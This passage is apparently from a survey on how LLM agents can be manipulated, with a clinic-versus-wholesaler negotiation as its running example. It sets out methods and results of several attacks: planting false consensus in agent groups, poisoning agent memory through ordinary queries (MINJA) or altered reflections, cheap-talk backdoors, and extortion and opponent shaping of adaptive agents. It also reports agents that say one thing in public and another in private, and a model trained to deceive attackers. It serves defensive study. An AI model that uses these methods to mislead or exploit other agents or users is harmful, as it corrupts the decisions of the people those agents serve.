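Huang and colleagues also tested whether a group protects its members, by pairing one attacker with one ordinary agent. Ordinary agents ended with the false answer in 45.6% of cases when paired with the attacker and 39.3% in a group of ten on the same questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is surprising because the attacker's share of the messages fell from a half to a tenth, and in the regression experiments extra clean examples helped as long as the attacker's share of the context fell.

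A likely reason is that the nine ordinary agents start giving the false answer too. In the runs with three attackers, an agent's chance of switching to the false answer in a given round was 9% if none of its ordinary peers had switched and 66% if at least five had. Part of that increase may come from the questions, because all the agents are easier to mislead about an obscure fact. The effect of peers also depended on the model. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, ended with the false answer in 83.3% of cases alone and 45.9% in the group, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 46.7% of cases alone and 70.7% in the group. Each of these figures comes from only 30 questions, but they are a good reason not to rely on extra agents as a defence.

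### Belief or deference

An agent might give the false answer out of deference, as a report of what the group thinks, because the private probe mentions the discussion. Huang and colleagues checked this by returning to the saved conversations and asking a sample of the agents again in different words. The table shows the results for the last round with three attackers.

| What the question asked for | Share of false answers |
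|---|---|
| An answer based on knowledge and the discussion (original) | 58.8% |
| The answer the agent itself believes | 53.1% |
| The same, with the agent's own earlier messages anonymised | 53.9% |
| The answer the group settled on | 61.5% |

Of the agents that had given the false answer, 86.4% gave it again as their own view and 9.1% returned to the truth. Anonymising the earlier messages made almost no difference, so the agents weren't just staying consistent with themselves. Among agents that reported a false group consensus, 13.7% still gave the true answer as their own, so agents could distinguish the two questions to some extent. Reporting the group's view therefore explains only a small part of the average result, though it matters more for some models. Asking for the agent's own view lowered the share of false answers from 69.8% to 54.8% for Google's Gemma 4, but only from 74.0%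 to 71.2% for GPT-OSS-120B.

This check shows that the agents weren't only summarising, but they may still have adopted the answer as their own because the group seemed to agree on it. Huang and colleagues describe the false answers as conformity to a perceived consensus. The discussion also stayed in the context for every version of the question. Without it, most agents would presumably have gone back to their old answers, since only 0.2% gave the false one before the discussion.

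Huang and colleagues also asked only one question per fact and gave the agents no decisions to make. They didn't check, for instance, whether an agent that answered "Orchies" would also name a different country of birth. Their experiments therefore show that an attacker can plant an answer, but not necessarily that the agent believes it.

The choice of questions probably made the agents easier to persuade. Huang and colleagues used a separate model to screen the questions, keeping those that it often answered correctly and almost never answered with the planted falsehood. For one question set they also dropped facts that it got right more than 90% of the time. Many of the remaining facts are ones a model recalls unreliably, such as the mother tongue of the mathematician Thomas Stieltjes. It is fairly reasonable for an unsure agent to change its answer when others sound certain. But uncertainty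 doesn't explain every change. In the comparison of pairs and groups, agents that had the right answer beforehand still ended with the false one in 38.6% of cases alone and 33.0% in a group. The agents also couldn't look anything up, and a single search would have settled many of these questions.

Most of the six models are small or low-cost, and none is among the leading models of late 2026. Better models might resist more, but knowing more facts doesn't guarantee it. GPT-OSS-120B and Tencent's HY3 both knew 85% of the facts in one question set. With three attackers, GPT-OSS-120B ended with the false answer on 80% of the facts it had known, and HY3 on 25%. A developer would have to test the particular model under this kind of pressure, as Huang and colleagues recommend. They also suggest recording agents' private answers during a discussion and intervening within the first few rounds.

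### Debates and public conformity

Earlier work on persuasion between agents mostly used debates, in which every agent has to state an answer in each round. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had three agents debate exam-style questions for three rounds and take a majority vote. One agent, the attacker, had to defend a wrong answer. When all three agents ran on GPT-3.5, the accuracy of the vote fell by 20 to 30 percentage points between the first and last rounds, depending on the question set. With GPT-4o, the change in accuracy ranged from a 6-point loss to a 9-point gain, and agreement with the attacker fell on all four question sets.

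GPT-4o was less resistant when the attacker wrote several arguments and used the one that a scoring model rated most convincing. On one question set, its gain of about 3 points became a loss of 5. Among the simple defences, more rounds didn't help, because agents that had switched to the wrong answer didn't switch back. Warning about a possible attacker helped most models. Amayuelas and colleagues recorded only stated answers, so they couldn't have detected an agent that changed its mind without saying so.

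Two other studies found that agents went along with the group in public while disagreeing in private, which is nearly the opposite of hidden belief. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) gave 16 of 20 agents a private objection to a policy, such as a compulsory return to the office, and told them they wanted to fit in. Depending on the model, 64 to 94% of these agents made neutral or supportive statements in the group. However, YS checked the assigned opinions only before the discussion, in a prompt without any group history, so the experiment could not detect whether the agents later changed their minds.

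Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* by collecting a public and an off-the-record answer at every turn, both with the same history in the context. The two answers normally differed in about 3% of turns. When the agent could lose something by disagreeing, such as a sponsor's support, they differed in roughly 40%. The size of the effect varied widely by model, from about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues decline to treat the off-the-record answer as what the model really believes, and the same caution applies to Huang and colleagues' probe.

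These results are compatible because the agents faced different situations. In the conformity studies, an agent had its own reasons for its position and a reason to hide it. In Huang and colleagues' chatroom, an agent had only an uncertain memory of a fact and faced no penalty for disagreeing. They compare their result to human groups, where a persistent minority tends to change private judgements more than public behaviour. That comparison doesn't explain much, because a pair has no minority and the lone agents adopted the false answer about as often. The simpler explanation is that the agents treated the claim as information.

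The wholesaler's story about a factory fire resembles the chatroom case more closely. The clinic's agent has no position of its own on the fire and usually can't check whether it happened. It might raise its offers without ever mentioning the fire in its replies.

### From a message to a memory

The chatroom agents saw only the last five rounds, so the attackers had to keep repeating their claim. If an agent has a memory, one mention may be enough. Suppose the clinic's agent closes the deal and writes itself a note that a fire has halved the supply of gloves. Months later, the software may retrieve it for a new deal. The claim is now in the agent's own words, possibly without the wholesaler's name. *Zombie Agents* (2026) points out that such a stored entry bypasses filters against hostile instructions because it comes from the agent's own trusted state.

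Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested the effect of a note planted in agents' memory. In their simulation, 64 GPT-4o-mini agents played students in groups and divided points between two other students by choosing one of 13 options. Option 7 was neutral, and lower numbers favoured the agent's own group. In one version, each point given to one student took a point from the other. When agents in this version divided points between a member of their own group and a member of the other, their average choice was 4.17 if both groups were agents. The average rose to 6.72, close to neutral, when the researchers told the agents that the other group was human.

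The attack tries to undo this restraint by persuading the agent that no real human is taking part. The attacker either writes this claim into the agent's profile or adds a sentence to each reflection (the short note the agent writes after a trial) before the software stores it. A program searches for effective sentences by trying candidates in short episodes and then asking the agent how likely a real person is to be involved. It favors the sentences that lower this estimate and has the weakest candidates rewritten. The search is inspired by GCG but uses the model's answers instead of gradients.

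The poisoned profile lowered the average choice only from 6.72 to 6.38, and its effect faded over the trials. Poisoned reflections lowered it to 3.05, and the effect lasted. Sentences that the attacker hadn't optimised still lowered it to 4.38, nearly two thirds of the full shift, so getting something into memory mattered more than wording it carefully. The effect was much smaller in another version of the game, where favouring one's own group made the other group lose twice as much. Unlike the chatroom study, this experiment measured a decision. The planted claim was true in the experiment, since all the "humans" were simulated.

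The attack assumes that the attacker can write directly to the agent's profile or memory, as a dishonest platform operator or compromised middleware could. This doesn't require white-box access to the model, but it does require far more control over the surrounding system than the wholesaler would have. As a defence, Wang and colleagues added a gate that detects unverified claims about who is human and rewrites them as notes of uncertainty before they enter memory. Against both forms of the attack combined, the gate brought the average back up from 2.88 to 6.96. It works only for this type of claim, so it would not catch the claim about the factory fire.

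### Poisoning a memory by asking questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed the need for write access to the memory. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users. Each record holds a past query and the agent's reasoning. For each new query, the software retrieves the most similar records and gives them to the agent as worked examples. The attacker might, for example, want any question about one patient to return another patient's data.

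The attacker begins with a normal query and adds a false reason for looking up the other patient. The agent accepts the reason in its own reasoning, and the software stores the result. The attacker then resends the query with shorter and shorter versions of the false reason. The agent keeps looking up the other patient because the software now retrieves its earlier mistakes as examples. Eventually, the memory contains an innocent-looking query followed by wrong reasoning. When the victim asks something similar, the agent retrieves that record and copies the mistake. MINJA produces misleading demonstrations like those in the earlier attacks on in-context learning, except that the agent writes them itself.

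Dong and colleagues tested agents for shopping, medical records and general questions, running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced the intended record, and the agent later repeated the wrong reasoning for 76.8% of the victims' queries. This second rate ranged from 57.0% on one set of medical records to 98.9% for one of the shopping agents. The attack took 10 or 15 queries per target, and in three of the four datasets it barely affected the agent's other work.

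The memories in these tests were small. As the number of ordinary queries rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical dataset, but stayed above 80% on the other medical dataset and the shopping task. *SMSR* (2026) reports that separate work also found that legitimate memories dilute the attack, and derives a formal guarantee from this effect. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also criticises the original tests as largely idealised. A busy agent would have far more than 100 records, so the published rates are probably too high for many real systems.

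Giving each user a separate memory would be a more direct defence, although Dong and colleagues note that an attacker could still take over someone's account. Using GPT-4o to flag suspicious queries worked less well. A prompt written for the medical agent caught 131 of 135 attack queries on one dataset but none against the shopping or question-answering agents. A general prompt caught 53 of 135 against the shopping agent, but on one medical dataset it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries, which would make the agent nearly useless.

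The wholesaler's most natural route is to tell the clinic's agent something false and let it take notes. Neither experiment covers this, because the wholesaler isn't a user of the agent and can't write to its memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) examines a similar path, in which an agent saves corrupted tool inputs during its normal work. It also explains why one proposed defence doesn't fit this case. The defence looks for memories that disagree with the others by comparing lines of reasoning, but a stored fact has no reasoning to compare. Storing and retrieving less may make the agent worse at long tasks, since *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that the memory policies that most improve those tasks also give attackers more openings.

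### Why separating instructions from data is not enough

Many defences against prompt injection try to make a model ignore instructions in untrusted text. Even a perfect defence of this kind would not stop the story about the factory fire, because the story contains no instruction. The clinic has told its agent to offer a sensible price given the supply, so if the agent raises its offer because of the story, it is following only the clinic's instructions.

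*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) therefore expects such a separation to stop many injections without fully solving the problem. Sorting data by trustworthiness would come closer to solving it, but attackers can interfere with the sorting too. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which untrusted data imitates the markers around trusted data, so the model treats it as trusted. A defence against false claims has to check where a claim came from and what supports it, preferably outside the model.

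### Auditing what an agent accepts

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a layer of software that does this before a claim can enter memory or affect an action. It keeps an explicit record of what the agent accepts, how strongly and on what evidence. A language model reads each incoming message and proposes a change to this record. The software then traces the sources, and treats several sources with a common origin as one. Finally, it accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for checking or rejects it. The largest change it allows is

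$$B = \eta\, Q\, (1-u)(1-r),$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the evidence, $u$ is the agent's uncertainty about the claim, $r$ measures signs of pressure such as urgency or unsupported repetition, and $\eta$ sets the scale. All but $\eta$ lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the wholesaler offers no proof of the fire, so that $Q = 0.2$, while $u = 0.5$, $r = 0.5$ and $\eta = 1$. The agent's acceptance of the claim can then rise by at most $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. With an independent trade report and no pressure, $Q$ might be 0.9 and $r$ zero, and the limit would be 0.45.

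Ten unsupported messages at 0.05 each would still add up to 0.5. The software therefore also compares the total change with all the evidence so far, and blocks changes whose evidence falls below a minimum quality. The limit shrinks as uncertainty grows, so an agent that knows little about a subject can learn the least from each message. This is questionable, because under Bayes' rule an uncertain agent would normally change its mind more easily.

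Li and colleagues tested a prototype with a GPT-4o-mini agent over four rounds. The attacks included sources with a hidden common origin, repeated persuasion, and gradual changes in what a trusted source claimed. Without a defence, the agent accepted an unsafe change in 74 of 240 cases. A list of approved sources reduced the count to 24. The full system reduced it to zero and blocked none of the 219 legitimate changes that the agent had approved. When the researchers removed the checks for common origin and accumulated change, the count returned to 74.

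This is strong evidence for those two checks, but the test favoured them. The attacks exploited what the checks look for, and the researchers had matched harmful and harmless cases on number of apparent sources, evidence and declared reliability. In another test, of 400 attacks on tools and memory, a simple list of trusted tools did as well as the full system. Li and colleagues call their initial results preliminary and leave forged sources and corrupted source registries to future work. Such an audit would probably have stopped the chatroom attackers, who gave no evidence. It might also have blocked honest corrections, because the ordinary agents had little evidence to give either.

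### A defender that misleads the attacker

An agent can also respond to a hostile counterpart by planting false beliefs in it. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Along*, trained a defender to do this to protect private facts, such as which team an employee works in. The attacker may already know part of the answer, such as the employee's division, and uses that knowledge to catch lies. The defender doesn't know how much the attacker knows. It succeeds only if the attacker ends the conversation satisfied with a wrong answer and has learned nothing new that is true.

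The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning on 225 scenarios and tested it on 75 others. The model earned one reward for fooling the attacker and another for correctly estimating what the attacker had known at the start. In the hard cases, where the attacker had some prior knowledge, its success rate rose from 13.2% to 42.4%. Much larger models without this training reached 34.4% (Gemini 3 Pro) and 26.7% (GPT-5.4). Rewarding only the estimate raised the success rate to 40.6%, so most of the skill seems to be working out what the attacker already believes. Across easy and hard cases together, Gemini 3 Pro still did better than the trained model, with 57.8% against 51.3%.

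The defender did less well against attackers it hadn't met in training. Its success rate in the hard cases fell to 31.2% against one that asked the same thing from several angles and to 34.4% against one that pretended to know more than it did. The measure undervalues plain refusal, which fooled the attacker in only 0.3% of hard cases but may still keep a secret. The clinic's agent can simply decline to reveal its $9 ceiling if it only needs to protect that number. Deception is more useful when a refusal would lead the attacker to try again with a better method, which is the reason Xiao and colleagues give for using it.

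They also assume that the other party is always hostile. A real buyer's agent would first have to decide whether the supplier is hostile, because lying to an honest one could cost the clinic a good contract. Xiao and colleagues take no position on whether models should mislead other agents, and they acknowledge that someone could reverse the roles in the training. The wholesaler could use the same method to train an agent that works out what the clinic's agent already knows about the glove market and tells it only lies consistent with that knowledge.

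## Exploiting an agent that adapts to its opponent

The wholesaler can steer the clinic's agent through its bids alone, by rewarding concessions and raising its prices when the agent holds firm. If the clinic's agent repeats whatever has worked in their past deals, it will drift towards generous offers. Neither a filter for hidden commands nor a fact-checker would flag the history of these deals, because it contains only real offers.

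The attack works only because the victim adapts. A buyer with a fixed rule may get a bad deal, but the wholesaler can't teach it anything. Most of the theory behind such attacks comes from game theory and reinforcement learning (in which an agent learns from rewards), and much of it is older than language-model agents.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players play many rounds, and in each round they choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For the two trading agents, cooperating could mean making a moderate offer and defecting could mean making a hard one. The table shows the usual payoffs, with the attacker's payoff listed first.

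| | Victim cooperates | Victim defects |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Attacker defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so two selfish players get 1 point each when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Over many rounds, they can reward and punish each other. A player using tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, which gives both players the same average score.

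Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that guarantee an unequal split. The attacker only has to remember the last round. Its strategy is a list of four probabilities of cooperating: after both players cooperated, after only the attacker did, after only the victim did, and after neither did. With the right probabilities, the long-run average scores of the attacker ($s_A$) and the victim ($s_V$) satisfy

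$$s_A - 1 = \chi\,(s_V - 1)$$

whatever the victim does. The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and $\chi$ is the extortion factor. If $\chi = 3$, the attacker always gains three times as much above that level as the victim does. For these payoffs, the four probabilities are

$$\big(1 - 2\varphi(\chi-1),\;\; 1 - \varphi(4\chi+1),\;\; \varphi(\chi+4),\;\; 0\big),$$

where $\varphi$ can be any positive number up to $1/(4\chi+1)$. With $\chi = 3$ the limit is $1/13$, and the midpoint, $\varphi = 1/26$, gives the strategy $(11/13,\, 1/2,\, 7/26,\, 0)$.

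Suppose the victim has learned to cooperate every time. Then only two outcomes are possible: both cooperate, or only the attacker defects. Let $c$ be the share of rounds in which both cooperate. The attacker switches to defecting with probability $2/13$ after such a round, and back to cooperating with probability $7/26$ after a round in which it defected. In the long run the two switches must be equally common, so

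$$\tfrac{2}{13}\,c = \tfrac{7}{26}\,(1-c), \qquad c = \tfrac{7}{11}.$$

The victim earns 3 in seven rounds out of eleven and nothing in the other four, an average of $21/11 \approx 1.91$. The attacker earns 3 in the same seven rounds and 5 in the other four, an average of $41/11 \approx 3.73$. The same calculation works for a victim that cooperates less often.

| How often the victim cooperates | Victim's average | Attacker's average |
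|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A victim that only tries to raise its own score will therefore learn to cooperate, and the attacker gains three points for every point the victim gains. Press and Dyson simulated such a victim, which improved its strategy in small steps, against an extorter with $\chi = 5$. In every run the victim ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 to the attacker's 3.94. Press and Dyson didn't prove that this always happens.

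Press and Dyson proved that, against an opponent who remembers only the last round, any strategy based on a longer history gives the same scores as some strategy based on one round. A larger context window therefore doesn't protect the victim from a fixed extorter.

They also found strategies that set the victim's long-run score to any value from 1 to 3, regardless of how the victim plays. An attacker could switch slowly between these strategies to reward any pattern it chooses in the victim's past moves. The wholesaler might use this to make the clinic's agent stop asking for rival quotes, although real bargaining has many more possible moves than the two in this game.

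### Refusing an extorter

A victim that understands what is happening can defect on purpose, which hurts both players but may lead the attacker to lower $\chi$. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Defecting doesn't help the victim if the attacker won't change its strategy.

People often give in to extortion. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, volunteers played against computer programs. When the games were long and the volunteers knew they faced a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs finished with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation gives. *Outlearning extortioners* argues for "unbending" strategies, which can lead to fairness and cooperation instead.

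The clinic can also buy elsewhere, an option the game leaves out. If a rival's offer is worth 2 a round, the clinic's agent should reject a deal that pays 1.91. The victim's best score under extortion is $(12+3\chi)/(2+3\chi)$, so the attacker would have to lower $\chi$ to $8/3$ to keep the clinic as a customer. A rule in the system prompt that requires regular rival quotes would limit the extortion, provided the agent can't learn to ignore it.

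### Differentiating through the victim's update

Press and Dyson derived their strategy by hand for one small game. Opponent shaping lets the attacker learn a strategy instead. The white-box form of this attack began with LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues designed to help selfish agents cooperate (*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, 2017).

Let $\theta^1$ be the attacker's policy parameters, $\theta^2$ the victim's, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected total payoffs. A naive learner treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment and moves its own parameters in the direction that raises its payoff. LOLA assumes that the victim is about to take such a step, of size $\eta$, and chooses its own step, of size $\delta$, with that in mind:

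$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 \;+\; \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2 .$$

The first term is the naive step. In the second, $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ measures how much the attacker gains when the victim's policy changes, and $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$ measures how the attacker's policy changes the direction in which the victim learns.

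For example, let $x$ be the discount on each extra box the clinic orders, and $y$ the number of extra boxes. The wholesaler earns $V^1 = (5-x)y$. The clinic earns $V^2 = (x-2)y$, because storing a surplus box costs it $2. At $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, raising the discount changes the wholesaler's immediate profit at a rate of −1, so a naive wholesaler would cut the discount. However, one more extra box is worth 4 to the wholesaler, and each dollar of discount adds 1 to the clinic's incentive to order. With $\eta = 0.5$, the second term is $4 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 2$, and the total is $-1 + 2 = +1$. LOLA raises the discount because doing so shifts the clinic's next update towards ordering more.

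Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2. Two naive learners averaged −1.99 each. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the naive learner got −1.54, so even the exploited learner did better than it would have against another naive learner. Two LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.04.

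This form of the attack requires access to the victim's parameters and payoffs. Foerster and colleagues removed the need for the parameters by fitting a surrogate model of the victim's policy to its observed moves. They tested this in a coin-collecting game where agents cooperate by taking coins of their own colour. Two LOLA agents with full access did so about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% when they used fitted models.

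LOLA looks only one update ahead and assumes that the other player is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because a LOLA agent expects to shape its opponent without having to adapt to the opponent's attempts to shape it.

A language model that adapts in context has no weight update to differentiate, so a white-box attacker would need gradients through the model's processing of the history, like those used to search over prompt tokens. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) takes a step in this direction by shaping an opponent's beliefs instead of its policy parameters. The method improved behaviour in controlled games but was sensitive to its settings in richer games with hidden roles.

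### Learning from many updates

An attacker can also learn by trial and error to shape how a victim learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, in which the attacker plays a larger game where each move is a whole episode of the ordinary game. The attacker chooses a policy for the episode, the victim plays and updates, and the attacker chooses its next policy. The attacker's reward is its total over 100 such updates, so it can accept an early loss if that makes the victim easier to exploit later. It never needs the victim's learning rule or gradients.

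Against a naive learner in the same prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the victim −2.14. LOLA averaged only −1.30 in these tests, and its victim −1.52. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the victim was cooperating, then switched repeatedly between extortion and plain defection. A player who always defects can't average less than −2, so the victim would have done better by defecting in every round. The victim's updates were too small to keep up with the changes in M-FOS's strategy. When Lu and colleagues gave the victim a full best response to each new policy, M-FOS used a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion and scored −0.71.

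In some of these results, the attacker had more than black-box access. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS could read the victim's current policy, although not how it learned. In the coin game, M-FOS saw only past play. It scored 44.26, while its victim, trained with the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, scored −24.62. The victim became more cooperative, but it was exploited, since it would have scored 4.25 against another PPO agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) nevertheless describes this case as guiding the partner towards "socially optimal cooperation".

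*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) presents a simpler version of the same idea. An inner loop lets the other players learn for 50 steps against a fixed policy, and an outer loop then improves that policy. The method has a white-box form, which computes gradients through all 50 steps, and a black-box form, which tries 256 slightly altered policies and moves towards the ones that earned more. Both forms matched the best alternative strategy in 11 of 12 two-player games and clearly beat it in the prisoner's dilemma. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) describes the method as M-FOS with a single agent that has no memory and updates only after each trial.

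These black-box methods require the attacker to practise many times on a victim that hasn't yet adapted, which is very difficult if the victim learns by changing its weights. It is easier if the victim learns only from its context, because each new conversation starts from the same weights. The wholesaler could open many small negotiations with the clinic's agent and reuse whatever worked, unless the agent carries memories from one negotiation to the next or the clinic limits the number of conversations.

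### Messages that carry no information

An attacker can shape a learner without taking part in the game. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), the attacker can only append a message to what the victim observes. The message depends only on the current state, so it gives the victim no new information. The attacker can't change the rewards, see the victim's actions or read its weights, and it must use the same rule for choosing messages throughout the victim's training.

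Lu and colleagues proved that such messages have no effect on a victim that stores a separate policy for every situation, provided it starts out treating all messages alike. The attack works on neural networks because they use the same weights in many situations, so what they learn in one affects the others. Depending on the attacker's goal, the messages slowed the victim's learning, improved it or planted a backdoor. In one task, the victim learned to move a robot arm to a blue circle, but after training, the attacker's messages made it reach for a yellow one.

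The attacker trained more than eight million victims from scratch to find the messages for one simple balancing task, which nobody could do with a large language model. The victim also learned through its weights, so the result doesn't show that meaningless text can shape an agent in context. Lee and Park's pricing agents make that plausible, because they changed their prices after a sentence about demand that they didn't need. A developer who knows that the channel is useless can block the attack completely by deleting it, but developers commonly include such inputs and let the agent learn during training which ones matter.

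### Extorting an agent that learns from its context

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied victims that adapt within a single game while their weights stay fixed. They used small recurrent networks with 128 hidden units, which carry a summary of the game from round to round. Each game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both players got 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1.

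Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against many simple opponents with random strategies. The agent learned to work out during the game, from play alone, which kind of opponent it faced and then to play the best response. This is a form of in-context learning. The attack does not depend on whether this learning resembles gradient descent inside the network, as some accounts of in-context learning claim.

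They then froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent by exploiting its habit of adapting. The frozen agent cooperated more as the game went on, and the extorter took the larger share. This is the clearest evidence that an attacker can exploit in-context updates through its moves alone. The attacker needed only the record of play, so its access was black-box.

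The extorter's gain depended on the training method. With the method that Weis and colleagues introduced, which plans ahead using a learned model of the game, the extorter earned about 0.9 a round, less than the 1 it would have earned from steady mutual cooperation. With A2C, a standard method, it earned about 1.25 against a victim trained the same way. Weis and colleagues suggest that the A2C attacker had learned a complicated strategy specific to its victim, whereas the other attacker's play looked more like regular extortion.

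Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within the game, and the weight updates reinforced the change until both cooperated. The game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak had pointed out in the online discussion *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012) that two fixed extorters leave each other with nothing, since they can't both have twice as much as the other. The networks avoided this outcome because they kept adapting, though some of the A2C pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

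Cooperation also emerged when agents played half their training games against each other and half against the simple opponents, without a separate extortion stage. Two ablations, each removing one ingredient, ended in mutual defection. In one, agents trained only against another learning agent, so they had no reason to learn to identify an opponent. In the other, agents received a description of their opponent at the start, so they didn't need to infer anything from its behaviour.

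In the second ablation, telling agents exactly whom they faced removed the pressure that led to cooperation. Identifying an agent's opponent as a security measure could therefore also make cooperation less likely. The result may not carry over to ordinary identity checks, because a verified name gives an agent much less information than the full description these agents received.

### Shaping language models through their weights

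*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the method to language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open-weight Google model with about 2 billion parameters. In each round, each model read a description of the game and the last pair of moves, then produced a single token as its move. The victim updated its weights with PPO after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes and could see a running count of all earlier outcomes.

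The experiments used five games. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, going straight beats an opponent who swerves, but both players get their worst payoff if both go straight. In the stag hunt, both players do best if both choose the risky option. The last game is a prisoner's dilemma that gives the shaper 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

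| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The highest possible payoff in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma was 4, so the shaper was defecting almost every time while the victim kept cooperating. The result held when the victims started with different tendencies to cooperate. The extra information alone didn't explain the exploitation, because a naive learner that could see the outcome counts within each episode still ended in mutual defection.

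This goes beyond extortion, which always leaves the victim some reason to cooperate. The victim could have raised its score from 0.10 to at least 1 by defecting. It may have defected too rarely to discover that defecting scored higher, or training may have ended before it could recover. Training the victim further while keeping the other agent fixed would show which explanation is right.

The victim in this study learned by weight updates. A deployed agent with fixed weights isn't exposed to this attack during a negotiation, although its developer could expose a later version by training on the logs. The developer would then have to restore earlier weights or keep the counterparty's games out of the training data, because erasing the conversation wouldn't undo the damage. Weis and colleagues' victim learned in context, but it was a tiny network trained only on this game. So neither study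 shows that moves alone can shape a large language model through its context.

### The missing test in large language models

The nearest test is probably *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), in which language models played a game between a seeker and a hider. The strongest programmed opponent models how another agent learns. Against it, the 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version scored −13.0 and −16.1. More reasoning effort didn't consistently help. Prompts, software and budgets differed between runs, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign that larger models are harder to exploit.

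A low score also doesn't prove that shaping took place, because an opponent can win by predicting a model's moves without changing how the model plays. To tell these apart, researchers could train a seller that controls only its prices against a buyer that is a large model with frozen weights, then repeat the games with the earlier rounds deleted from the buyer's context. Any extra profit that disappeared would have come from the buyer's adaptation. They could also pair the shaped buyer with a neutral seller and check whether its concessions continue. No one appears to have published this experiment.

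There are reasons to expect such exploitation to work to some degree. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes a negotiator that uses a language model to imitate its opponent, based on their previous negotiations. The method tracks only the opponent's average behaviour and in effect treats the opponent as fixed. A seller could be generous in several small deals and then tough in a large one, which the average would predict poorly. However, a large language model has been trained on a lot of text about bargaining and the prisoner's dilemma, so it may recognise extortion in a way that a network trained only on wins and losses can't.

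### When being easy to shape is useful

In a game like matching pennies, the victim loses whatever the shaper gains, so being easy to shape can only hurt. In the stag hunt, the shaper tripled its partner's score by leading it out of a bad habit. In the prisoner's dilemma, shaping can help or hurt the other agent. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly learns exploitation when it trains against naive learners and reciprocity when it trains against another shaper. The main danger is therefore one-sided shaping, and a clinic that deploys an ordinary adaptive agent against a wholesaler's trained shaper would be exposed to it.

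Some shapers are designed to benefit the group. Balaguer and colleagues trained one to divide the proceeds of a shared fund so that its contributors would learn to pay in more. It raised total welfare among simulated players and in groups of four people, although the analysis excluded 39% of the responses because participants had dropped out.

Two agents that shape each other don't always reach a good outcome. When Lu and colleagues had two LOLA agents play chicken, each tried to force the other to swerve, and they averaged −85.96 in a game whose worst payoff is −100. Cooperation between the players can also harm people outside the game. If two wholesalers' agents teach each other to keep prices high, they are cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, but the clinic pays the higher prices.

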